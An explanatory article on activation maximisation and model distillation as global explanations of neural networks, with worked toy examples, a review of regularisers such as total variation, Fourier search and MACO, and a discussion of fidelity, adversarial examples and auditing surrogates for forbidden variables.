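# Activation maximisation and model distillation as global explanations of neural networks

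## What a global explanation is and which method answers which question

Activation maximisation and model distillation are both global explanations, meaning that they explain what a trained neural network does in general rather than why it gave one particular answer. *Flow AM* (Hanxiao Tan, 2024) names activation maximisation and rule distillation as the typical examples. Activation maximisation searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Distillation trains a second, simpler model to give the same answers as the network, so that people can read the simpler model instead. The two methods support quite different conclusions because activation maximisation produces an input, usually a picture, while distillation produces a model.

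### How a network turns an input into an answer

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs in colour photographs 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Each pixel has three numbers (red, green and blue), so the network has to map 30,000 numbers onto a 0 or a 1. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of examples labelled with the right answers.

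A neural network has layers of units between its input and its answer. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In image networks, "unit" can also mean a channel, which repeats one small calculation at every position in the picture and so outputs a map of numbers. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

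An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, makes the terms concrete. It sorts loan applications using two inputs, yearly income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It has two units in the middle:

$$A=\max(0,\ \text{debt}-0.5\times\text{income}),\qquad B=\max(0,\ \text{income}-4)$$

The logit for "refuse" is $2A$ and the logit for "grant" is $B+1$. For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 40,000, $A=4-2.5=1.5$ and $B=5-4=1$, so the logits are 3 for refusal and 2 for granting. Raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 73% for refusal and 27% for granting.

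The gradient of an output with respect to the input lists how fast that output changes as each input number changes, while the weights stay fixed. For this applicant, the refusal logit rises by 2 with every extra 10,000 of debt and falls by 1 with every extra 10,000 of income, so the gradient is $(-1, 2)$, with income listed first. Calculating gradients takes little computation even for very large networks, and activation maximisation usually depends on them.

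Anyone can understand a two-unit network by reading its formulas. But Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that a single prediction from a real network can involve millions of multiplications, which no person can follow from input to answer.

### One decision or all of them

If the applicant asks why the lender refused, a useful reply is a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Either a debt just under 35,000 or an income just over 55,000 would have been enough. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, classes counterfactuals as a local method in *Annexe 3* and gives loan decisions as a case where they help people see what to change.

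"Local" means that the explanation holds for this applicant and perhaps for similar ones. For another applicant, with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, both middle units output zero and both logits have a gradient of zero, so a small change in income or debt has no effect. We could not have inferred this from the first applicant's counterfactual.

A global explanation has to cover the whole range of inputs. Whether people need a global or a local explanation depends partly on who checks the decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recommend local explanations when a person plans to review each decision, and global ones for vetting a model before it starts making decisions unsupervised. In *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs* (2022), Hanxiao Tan concedes that a global explanation may not be precise for each case. "High debt relative to income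 leads to refusal" is a fair global statement about the loan network, but the first applicant could not learn from it that paying off a little over 5,000 would have secured the loan.

### Two senses of "global"

Molnar defines global methods as those that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Distillation fits that definition. Activation maximisation does not, really, since it involves no averaging and can do without a dataset. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it as

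$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for input $x$. The result, $x^{*}$, is the input at which that activation is highest. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat in the 1950s and recorded which ones made a given brain cell fire; Erhan, Bengio and others carried it over to artificial networks in 2009.

So $x^{*}$ is global in the sense that it concerns the network and no particular case. When the chosen unit is the logit of a class, Tan treats the result as an ideal input for that class and as a global explanation of the entire network. This seems to overstate how much the input explains. If income and debt in the loan network are both limited to between 0 and 100,000, the input that maximises unit $A$ is an applicant with no income and a debt of 100,000, for whom $A=10$. A reader correctly learns from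 this that $A$ responds to debt unmatched by income, but not where refusals begin, how $A$ weighs against $B$, or whether any such applicant exists.

Unit $B$ reaches its maximum at an income of 100,000 and any level of debt, because debt does not enter its formula. The search will return whatever debt it started from, and a reader may mistake that number for a finding.

Activation maximisation also explains one part at a time. The image classifier Inception V1 has more than 5,000 channels across nine layers, according to Molnar's chapter *Learned Features*. Making an image for each channel would produce thousands of images, and they still would not show how the channels combine.

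We can look for what strongly activates a unit with less computation by running a collection of real inputs through the network and keeping those with the highest activations, called the unit's dataset examples. These have the advantage of being real, but real pictures often contain several objects. In Molnar's illustration, the top pictures for a channel show a dog and a tennis ball, so the viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the pair. An input built from scratch can, in principle, contain one without the other.

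Distillation trains a simpler model, called the student or surrogate, to reproduce the answers of the network being explained, called the teacher. The person doing the explaining feeds inputs to the teacher, records its answers and trains the student on them, without examining the teacher's internals. A student for the loan network might be the single rule "refuse if the debt exceeds 30,000". Unlike $x^{*}$, the rule covers every possible applicant. But nothing in it corresponds to $A$ or $B$, and a network with entirely different units could have produced the same student if it gave the same answers.

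The rule is also wrong about some applicants. The network refuses applicants with incomes up to 40,000 once their debt passes 5,000 plus half their income, and those with higher incomes once their debt passes their income minus 15,000. The rule merges these two regimes into a single threshold. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) identifies such merging as a general risk of global surrogates and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Exact copies exist for some kinds of model. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe an algorithm that turns a large collection of decision trees into one tree that gives the same answer for every input. They note that most students have to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of inputs.

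### Fidelity and accuracy

Since the student is approximate, people need a measure of how approximate. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the network's own behaviour on stated inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani define it for a student $E$ and a network $B$ as

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, and the average runs over the data. In plain terms, it is the share of inputs on which student and teacher agree. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model agrees with the truth.

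Suppose, to see the difference, that the lender had lent to all five of these applicants regardless and waited:

| Income | Debt | Network | Student | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40,000 | refuse | refuse | default |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | grant | grant | repaid |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | refuse | grant | repaid |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | grant | grant | default |
| 40,000 | 50,000 | refuse | refuse | default |

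The student agrees with the network on four applicants out of five, so its fidelity is 80%. The network is right about three applicants and the student about four, so the student is the better predictor. But it fails as an explanation of the network on the third applicant, because it is right there and the network is wrong.

A student can also imitate a network closely but predict the true outcomes much less well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then a linear student to imitate it. The scores are $R^2$ values, for which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The student scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78. That linear model was therefore a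 better simple account of what drives insurance costs than the student was. The student was a fairly good summary of what the network does, though the 0.08 it missed evidently included much of the network's advantage over a linear model.

### Distillation for compression

Distillation is mainly used to make models smaller and faster, not to explain them. It began as a way to transfer what a large, complex model had learned to a faster, simpler one, according to *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017). *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that each query to a large language model takes so much computation and memory that routine service becomes slow and expensive. The paper's leading example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers distilled its abilities into much smaller networks.

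A student of that sort only has to perform well and take little compute. A student with ten million weights, a hundredth of its teacher's billion, is still as opaque as the teacher. Vidal and Ferry say a surrogate has to come from a class of models that people can interpret, such as decision trees, rule lists or linear models with few terms. Even models in these classes may not be fully interpretable. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest cases, such as very short trees. The literature calls both practices distillation, so a report that somebody has "distilled" a network doesn't establish whether anybody now understands it better.

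### Matching the method to the question

A readable student is well suited to showing which inputs drive decisions overall. Tan and colleagues tested this on a risk score that the Chicago police used to estimate a person's chance of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 input variables, but the police had stated that the score used only 8 of them. The student was given all 16 and assigned importance only to those 8. On a simpler score for weapon possession with a public formula, the student recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1.

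The method worked less well on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. Even the best student was typically off by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the researchers suspected that their data lacked inputs the real score used. A student can show the influence of an unrecorded variable only through recorded variables that correlate with it. To check the student, an auditor can shuffle one input at a time across the dataset and measure how much the network's errors grow. The ICO lists this method as global variable importance.

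Establishing whether a model uses a forbidden variable, such as race, is harder. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, then produced a set of rules that imitated it with 98.2% fidelity and mentioned neither. They showed law students either the model itself or one of several imitations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real model said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the rules without race and gender. The study had only 41 participants, about ten per version, but the gap is very large. Another imitation, with 98.9% fidelity, did mention race and gender, and 10% of those who saw it trusted the model. The two imitations had such similar fidelity scores that the scores were almost no help in identifying the misleading one.

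Correlation between inputs can make a distilled explanation false even when its fidelity is perfect. In the proof, two inputs always have the same value, and the network uses the forbidden one while the student uses the permitted one. The two models therefore never disagree, although the student misrepresents which input the network uses. Real variables rarely match exactly, but several combined can closely approximate another.

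The bail rules omitted race because the researchers had barred it. An honest auditor would follow the advice of Tan and colleagues and include protected variables among the student's inputs, even when the teacher never received them. This prevents deliberate omission, but the result can still be ambiguous. If the student gives weight to race, the teacher may use race directly, or it may have picked up the same pattern from correlated inputs such as income or education. If the teacher takes race as an input and the auditor can query it, a more direct test is to change only race and see whether the output changes. If the teacher never receives race, this test is impossible, and the auditor has to compare the teacher's results across groups.

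| Question | Activation maximisation | Distillation | Another tool to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this unit respond to? | Yes, at its extreme | No; the student has no matching unit | Dataset examples |
| Which inputs drive decisions overall? | No | Yes, approximately, if people can read the student and its fidelity is high | Shuffling one input at a time |
| Does the model use a forbidden variable? | No; an extreme input is weak evidence about ordinary cases | A clue, but correlated inputs can mislead | Changing that variable alone |
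| Why did the lender refuse this loan? | No | Not reliably | A counterfactual |

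## Finding the input that most excites a unit

Taken literally, the instruction to find the input with the highest activation often has no answer. If a unit outputs $\max(0,\ 3x_1+4x_2)$, the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives 5, the input $(6, 8)$ gives 50, and larger inputs give more without end. The search therefore needs a limit on the size of the input. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fixed the input's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

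$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\ \text{s.t.}\ \lVert x\rVert=\rho}\ h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\rho$ is the fixed norm. No formula gives $x^{*}$ directly for a deep network, so people look for it by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the input in the direction that raises the activation fastest.

### The procedure

1. Choose the target, for example one channel or one class.
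2. Choose the objective, the single number that the search will raise. A channel outputs a whole map, so one has to decide whether to raise one value in the map or the average of all of them.
3. Fill the input with random numbers. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel evenly from the range 0 to 1.
4. Run the network on this input, calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to every input number, and add a small multiple of it to the input: $x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon\,\partial h/\partial x_t$. The step size $\varepsilon$ comes from trial and error.
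5. Rescale the input to the fixed norm. Erhan and colleagues used the average norm of the examples in their dataset.
6. Repeat the step and the rescaling until the activation barely rises, passes a chosen threshold, or a set number of steps runs out.
7. Start again from other random inputs and compare the results.

The search works like training a network, except that the input changes while the weights stay fixed. The number of steps varies a lot. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps per image, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000.

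### One peak

The unit $a(x)=\max(0,\ 3x_1+4x_2)$ has gradient $(3, 4)$ wherever its output is positive. If the norm is fixed at 1, the permitted inputs form a circle. A search with step size 0.1 that starts at $(1, 0)$, where the activation is 3, first moves to $(1.3, 0.4)$, which has a norm of 1.36. Dividing by 1.36 brings the input back to the circle at about $(0.96, 0.29)$, where the activation is 4.04. Three more rounds raise it to 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91.

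The search settles at $(0.6, 0.8)$ with an activation of 5. This input points in the same direction as the weights $(3, 4)$, and no other input of norm 1 gives a larger sum. For a unit connected directly to the input, the answer is a scaled copy of its weights, so no search is needed. The search is useful for units in later layers, whose weights don't apply directly to the input.

Starting at $(-1, 0)$ fails because the weighted sum there is $-3$. The unit outputs zero at that point and at all nearby inputs, so the gradient is zero and the input never moves. The same happens for starting points on half of the circle. Erhan and colleagues maximised the weighted sum before the non-linear function is applied, and that sum still has a slope where the output is flat.

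Another way to bound the input is to subtract a penalty for its size. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for the score $S_c$ of a class:

$$\arg\max_{I}\ S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

For the unit above, the penalised solution is $(3, 4)/(2\lambda)$. It has the same direction as before, and $\lambda$ sets its length. With $\lambda=2.5$, the solution is $(0.6, 0.8)$ again.

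### Two peaks

Now consider a unit that responds to two unrelated patterns:

$$a(x)=\max(3x_1+4x_2,\ -4x_1)$$

On the circle this has a peak of 5 at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a lower peak of 4 at $(-1, 0)$. At the lower peak, any small move along the circle reduces the activation, so gradient ascent stops there without finding the higher one. Which peak the search reaches depends on where it starts: it climbs to 5 from $(0, 1)$ and to 4 from $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The line $7x_1+4x_2=0$ separates the two regions and cuts the circle in half, so a random start has an even chance of ending at either peak.

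If several starts give different results, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. Averaging does badly here because the midpoint of the two peaks, $(-0.2, 0.4)$, has an activation of 1, and rescaling it to norm 1 raises this only to 2.24, well below either peak. Keeping the highest result shows a true peak but hides the other one. A reader who saw only $(0.6, 0.8)$ would conclude that the unit responds to positive $x_1$, when a strongly negative $x_1$ produces 80% of the maximum. Displaying all the results is safest, which matters in practice because units in real image networks often have several facets, meaning that several different kinds of picture excite them.

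### The experiments of 2009

Erhan and colleagues wanted to see what units beyond the first layer had learned, at a time when researchers mostly displayed first-layer weights. They examined deep belief networks, which learn a probability model of their data layer by layer, and stacks of denoising autoencoders, whose layers learn to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. Each network had three layers of units. The data were 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and 100,000 patches of natural photographs, 12 pixels square.

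The researchers ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Some third-layer units trained on digits gave shapes resembling parts of digits, while units trained on photographs gave gratings and corners. Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, who had expected many separate peaks because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tended to have one dominant peak.

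Nine starts are too few to tell which. In the two-peak example above, nine random starts would all miss the lower peak only about once in 500 attempts. But if only one start in twenty led to a second peak, nine starts would miss it 63% of the time. The agreement therefore rules out a second peak that is easy to reach, but there could still be peaks that few starts reach.

They also checked whether the patterns were specific to their units. They fed each unit's best pattern to the network and recorded the responses of the other units in the layer. After adjusting for units that respond to very many patterns, they found that each pattern generally excited its own unit most strongly. This result concerns relative responses, so other units may also have responded to the pattern.

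When they enlarged the photograph patches from 12 to 20 pixels square, the search no longer arrived at the same pattern from different starting points. They suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier data were so simple.

But larger networks soon gave some encouraging results. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled video frames. The output of one unit separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. A search for the input of fixed norm that most excited this unit produced an image of a face. Le and colleagues also had dataset examples that agreed with this image, a useful safeguard because, as they warn, the search can stop at a local peak.

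### Which number to maximise

Both networks learned these units without class labels, so researchers had to work out afterwards what each unit stood for. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so the meaning of each output was known in advance. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image in their network, and added that average back at the end. The resulting images contained recognisable parts of the class, such as dog faces.

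A class is one of several possible targets. Olah and colleagues compare these:

| Target | Number to maximise | What the image is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One value in a channel's map | The pattern that excites the unit at one place in the picture |
| Channel | The average of the whole map | The same pattern, usually repeated across the picture |
| Whole layer | The sum of the squares of all its activations | A mixture of everything the layer responds to |
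| Class logit | The raw score for the class | Whatever adds to that score |
| Class probability | The score after conversion to a probability | Whatever separates the class from the others |

The target can also be a direction (a weighted combination of units), as in *Probing the Probes* (2025). *SALVE* (2025) uses features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many. The search stays the same because it needs only a number to maximise and the gradient of that number with respect to the input.

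Maximising a class's logit usually gives a better image than maximising its probability. Converting logits to probabilities divides by a total over all the classes, so the probability of one class depends on every logit. Suppose a network has three classes, dog, cat and car. An image with logits of 2, $-6$ and $-6$ has a dog probability of 99.9%. An image with logits of 10, 9 and 9 has a dog probability of only 58%, although its dog logit is five times as high. A search can therefore raise the dog probability by removing evidence for cats and cars without adding any for dogs. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits, and found that maximising probabilities gave less distinct images.

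Olah and colleagues had the same experience with image quality but suggest another possible cause, that converting logits to probabilities makes the search itself harder. The derivative of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. In a network with 1,000 classes, a random start might have a probability of about 0.001, so the gradient through that logit is about a thousandth of what it would be when maximising the logit directly. Working with logarithms avoids these tiny gradients, but Olah and colleagues tried a reformulation of that kind and found it no better than raw probabilities. This is some evidence against their explanation and for the older one.

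Logits can also mislead. In the loan network, the "grant" logit ignores debt, so a search for its maximum may well return an applicant with an income and a debt of 100,000 each. No applicant has a higher "grant" logit than this one's 7, but the "refuse" logit is 10, so the network refuses the loan with a probability of 95%. Maximising the probability of "grant" instead would lower the debt to 50,000 or below, where the network grants the loan with a probability of 99.9%.

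Nguyen and colleagues similarly report in their 2019 survey of work with photographs that an image made to excite the output for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly too. They recommend maximising the probability, or its logarithm, for seeing what is unique to a class. The logit is better for seeing what contributes to the class's score.

### Why the images look like noise

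On modern image networks, the procedure described so far usually produces unrecognisable pictures. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues' survey, a search for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a widely used classifier, produces an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Such images are full of high-frequency patterns, in which colours change sharply from one pixel to the next. According to Olah and colleagues, carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove these patterns. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) maximised class probabilities by gradient ascent and obtained mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

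The search has succeeded in these cases, since the activations are very high. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in stages. While they were tuning the method, every search that did not start from a plausible picture collapsed into high-frequency noise. Even with such a start, the images for two channels were a jumble of animal parts and, at some stages, noise. Yet the activations peaked at 14.3 and 11.7, compared with 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5 in normal operation. The images show what drives each channel highest, but they are not much help in understanding what the channel does with ordinary pictures.

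*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains part of the cause with simple arithmetic. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.004, the sum grows by about 6. A change of 0.004 is about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by less than 0.02. The pattern therefore matches the weights pixel by pixel, though it may look random to a person.

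The same change to a digit image of 784 pixels would add only 0.03. This may partly explain why the plain method worked for Erhan and colleagues on small images. Their networks also lacked the pooling layers and strided convolutions that shrink the maps in most image networks, and Olah and colleagues suspect that these operations also add noise. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small block of a map, so the gradient flows back only to that number's position, which leaves a checkerboard. A strided convolution skips positions as it moves across the picture, so some pixels enter more calculations than others.

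In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a common image classifier. The gradient's high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling layer and fell when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so some of the noise comes from the network's architecture and carries no information about what it learned.

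This can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues also produced static-like images without using gradients. They made random changes to images and kept those that raised the network's confidence. Within 50 rounds, a network for handwritten digits was 99.99% confident in images that looked nothing like digits. The method worked much less well on a photograph classifier, where median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. Their leading hypothesis is that training only requires a classifier to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can extend far beyond anything resembling a lion.

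*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the same problem in CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as comparable lists of numbers. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in a picture to 512, so a great many different pictures have nearly the same representation. Some look natural, but a direct search over pixels typically ends at one that looks like noise.

### The link to adversarial examples

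An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs by a search very like activation maximisation. They started from a correctly classified photograph and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Activation maximisation on a class starts from noise instead and does not have to stay close to a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that it easily produces an adversarial example if it starts from a photograph.

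Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, provide the best evidence that the two phenomena share a cause. They trained one ResNet-50 in the usual way and another adversarially. In adversarial training, the programme searches for the small alteration to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. The researchers then ran gradient ascent, with no measures against noise, on units in the layer just before the logits.

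The search raised activations on the ordinary network, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting picture. The same search produced recognisable features on the adversarially trained network. Different starting images, including random noise, led to the same concept for a given unit, which also appeared in the unit's dataset examples. The two networks had the same architecture, so pooling and strides alone can't explain the difference. Sensitivity to small, precisely aligned changes seems to matter more.

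Adversarial training produces a different network with different units, so it does not help explain an existing one. To do that, one has to constrain the search with regularisers that steer it away from noise. This is harder with newer architectures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated an image for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, using a search already designed to favour smooth patterns. The images still had far more high-frequency content than real photographs, a problem that Fel and colleagues had not seen in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

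## Making the resulting images readable

Researchers keep the search away from static in two ways: they subtract a penalty from the activation, or they limit which images the search can reach. Both count as regularisers. With a penalty, the search becomes

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is high for images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty on input size that Simonyan and colleagues used has this form, but it does little against static, because a faint image can be just as noisy as a strong one.

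*Feature Visualization* places regularisers on a scale from weak to strong. At one end, with no regulariser, the search returns static. Dataset examples are at the other end. Stronger regularisers give more natural images but make it harder to tell which parts come from the network and which from the regulariser.

### Smoothness penalties and blur

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take a row of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and an invented unit that responds to three patterns as follows:

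| Row | Total variation | Activation | Score, $\lambda=0.5$ | Score, $\lambda=2$ | Score, $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 10 | 8.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The alternating pattern still scores highest under the weak penalty, but an edge does under the middle one and plain white under the strong one. A viewer who saw only the highest-scoring row would describe the unit in three different ways, depending on the penalty strength chosen before the search.

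Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. A blur weakens fine patterns more than broad ones, so it acts as a penalty that grows with frequency, which is how rapidly a pattern alternates across the image. Both methods take little compute and assume little about photographs except that they are mostly smooth. However, they also suppress real fine detail, including edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, reduces this problem a little.

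These simple penalties are still used. *SALVE*, for example, combines total variation and a penalty on large pixel values with random transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Another way to suppress static is to require that an image still excites the unit after small changes. At each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before calculating the gradient, so the search raises the average activation over many altered copies. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

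Fine patterns do badly under this treatment because they depend on exact alignment. Suppose a unit has eight weights that alternate between 1 and −1. An input with the same values gives a sum of 8, but shifting it by one pixel (with the last pixel wrapping round to the front) gives −8, so the average is 0. If the weights are instead four 1s followed by four −1s, the matching input gives 8 and its shifted copy gives 4, for an average of 6.

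The method needs no model of what photographs look like. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations help a lot, especially alongside a penalty on high frequencies. But the method assumes that the unit's response changes little under small shifts. If a network depended on alternating stripes in an exact position, the resulting images would not show this.

Transformations also lower the activation the search can reach. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Using the Fourier method described next, the search reached an average class logit of 12.4 without transformations and 3.2 with them.

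### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different directions and frequencies. The Fourier transform measures how much of each wave an image contains, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image from the waves. Photographs contain much more of the broad waves than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues therefore ran gradient ascent on the waves, after scaling them so that each had equal energy in typical photographs. They made a similar adjustment for colours, since the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

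With this scaling, the amount of a wave in the image is $wz$, where $w$ is a fixed scale and $z$ is the number that the search adjusts. If the activation rises by $g$ per unit of the wave, a gradient step with learning rate $\varepsilon$ changes $z$ by $\varepsilon wg$ and the amount of the wave by $\varepsilon w^2g$. If $w=1$ for a broad wave and $w=0.1$ for a fine one, the fine wave grows 100 times more slowly for the same $g$.

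The wave-based search can still reach every image, and each image still produces the same activation, so the peaks haven't moved. The search climbs towards them by a different route and may end at a different peak. Olah and colleagues got better images sooner this way, but could not tell whether the new route only saves time or also acts as a regulariser. Their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, which suggests slow progress towards the same place. But the wave-based search also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with all other regularisers off.

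On deep modern networks, the fine waves return. Fel and colleagues suspect that the extra weight on low frequencies no longer works at such depth, and they report that no number of added transformations solves the problem. The arithmetic above shows how the weighting could fail. If a network's activation is 1,000 times as sensitive to a fine wave as to a broad one, slowing the fine wave's growth a hundredfold still leaves it growing ten times as fast as the broad one. The excess of fine detail in their transformer images fits this account, but the account doesn't explain why depth should increase the sensitivity.

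### MACO

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), fixes the contrast of each wave and changes only its position. The Fourier transform describes a wave by a complex number $re^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the contrast of the stripes and the phase $\varphi$ is their position. For example, $3+4i$ has a magnitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. MACO can change it to $4+3i$, which moves the stripes, but not to $6+8i$, which would double their contrast.

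1. Take the Fourier transform of a large set of photographs and average the magnitude of each wave. This has to happen only once.
2. Give each wave its average magnitude and a starting phase.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get an image.
4. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then cut out a random part of the image, on average a quarter of it, and enlarge that part to full size.
5. Run the network, calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and adjust only the phases.
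6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Fel and colleagues used 256 rounds.

MACO leaves the phase free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Its constraint has no $\lambda$ to choose and is a stricter version of the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. An image's squared norm is proportional to the sum of its squared magnitudes, so fixing the magnitudes fixes both the norm and each wave's contribution to it.

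MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and makes areas with small average gradients transparent, so viewers see mostly the parts of the image that most affected the activation being maximised.

Fel and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another on FlexiViT to find out which ones matter. Two of their measures compare the generated images with real ones. The first is the distance, measured inside the network, between the generated images and real images of the same class. The second is FID, which compares the statistics of the two sets of images. On both measures, a lower score indicates more natural images.

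| Method | Distance from real images | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without transparency, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

With crops and noise, MACO's images are more natural than those of the older Fourier method and activate the class more strongly. Without crops and noise, fixing the magnitudes makes little difference, as the distance is slightly better than the Fourier method's and the FID slightly worse. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining fixed magnitudes with crops and noise. MACO's own versions still show a trade-off between naturalness and activation, with the most natural version reaching less than half the logit of the least natural.

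The constraint uses only average magnitudes, so it contains no information about what a shark or a candle looks like. But it can still hide some of what a unit responds to. For example, if a unit responds to dense, fine stripes, MACO cannot show them at a higher contrast than the average photograph has. Fel and colleagues accept that exposing what a network relies on, including accidental cues, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

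MACO is now commonly used to visualise groups of units as well as single units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to maximise the summed activation of the units that contributed most to a prediction.

### Learned image generators

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, ran gradient ascent on the code $y$ and left the drawing to the generator $G$:

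$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\ \big[a(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\big]$$

Their generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and activations, and to fool a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. At each step of the search, the generator produces an image, the network under study computes the activation, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code, while their weights stay fixed.

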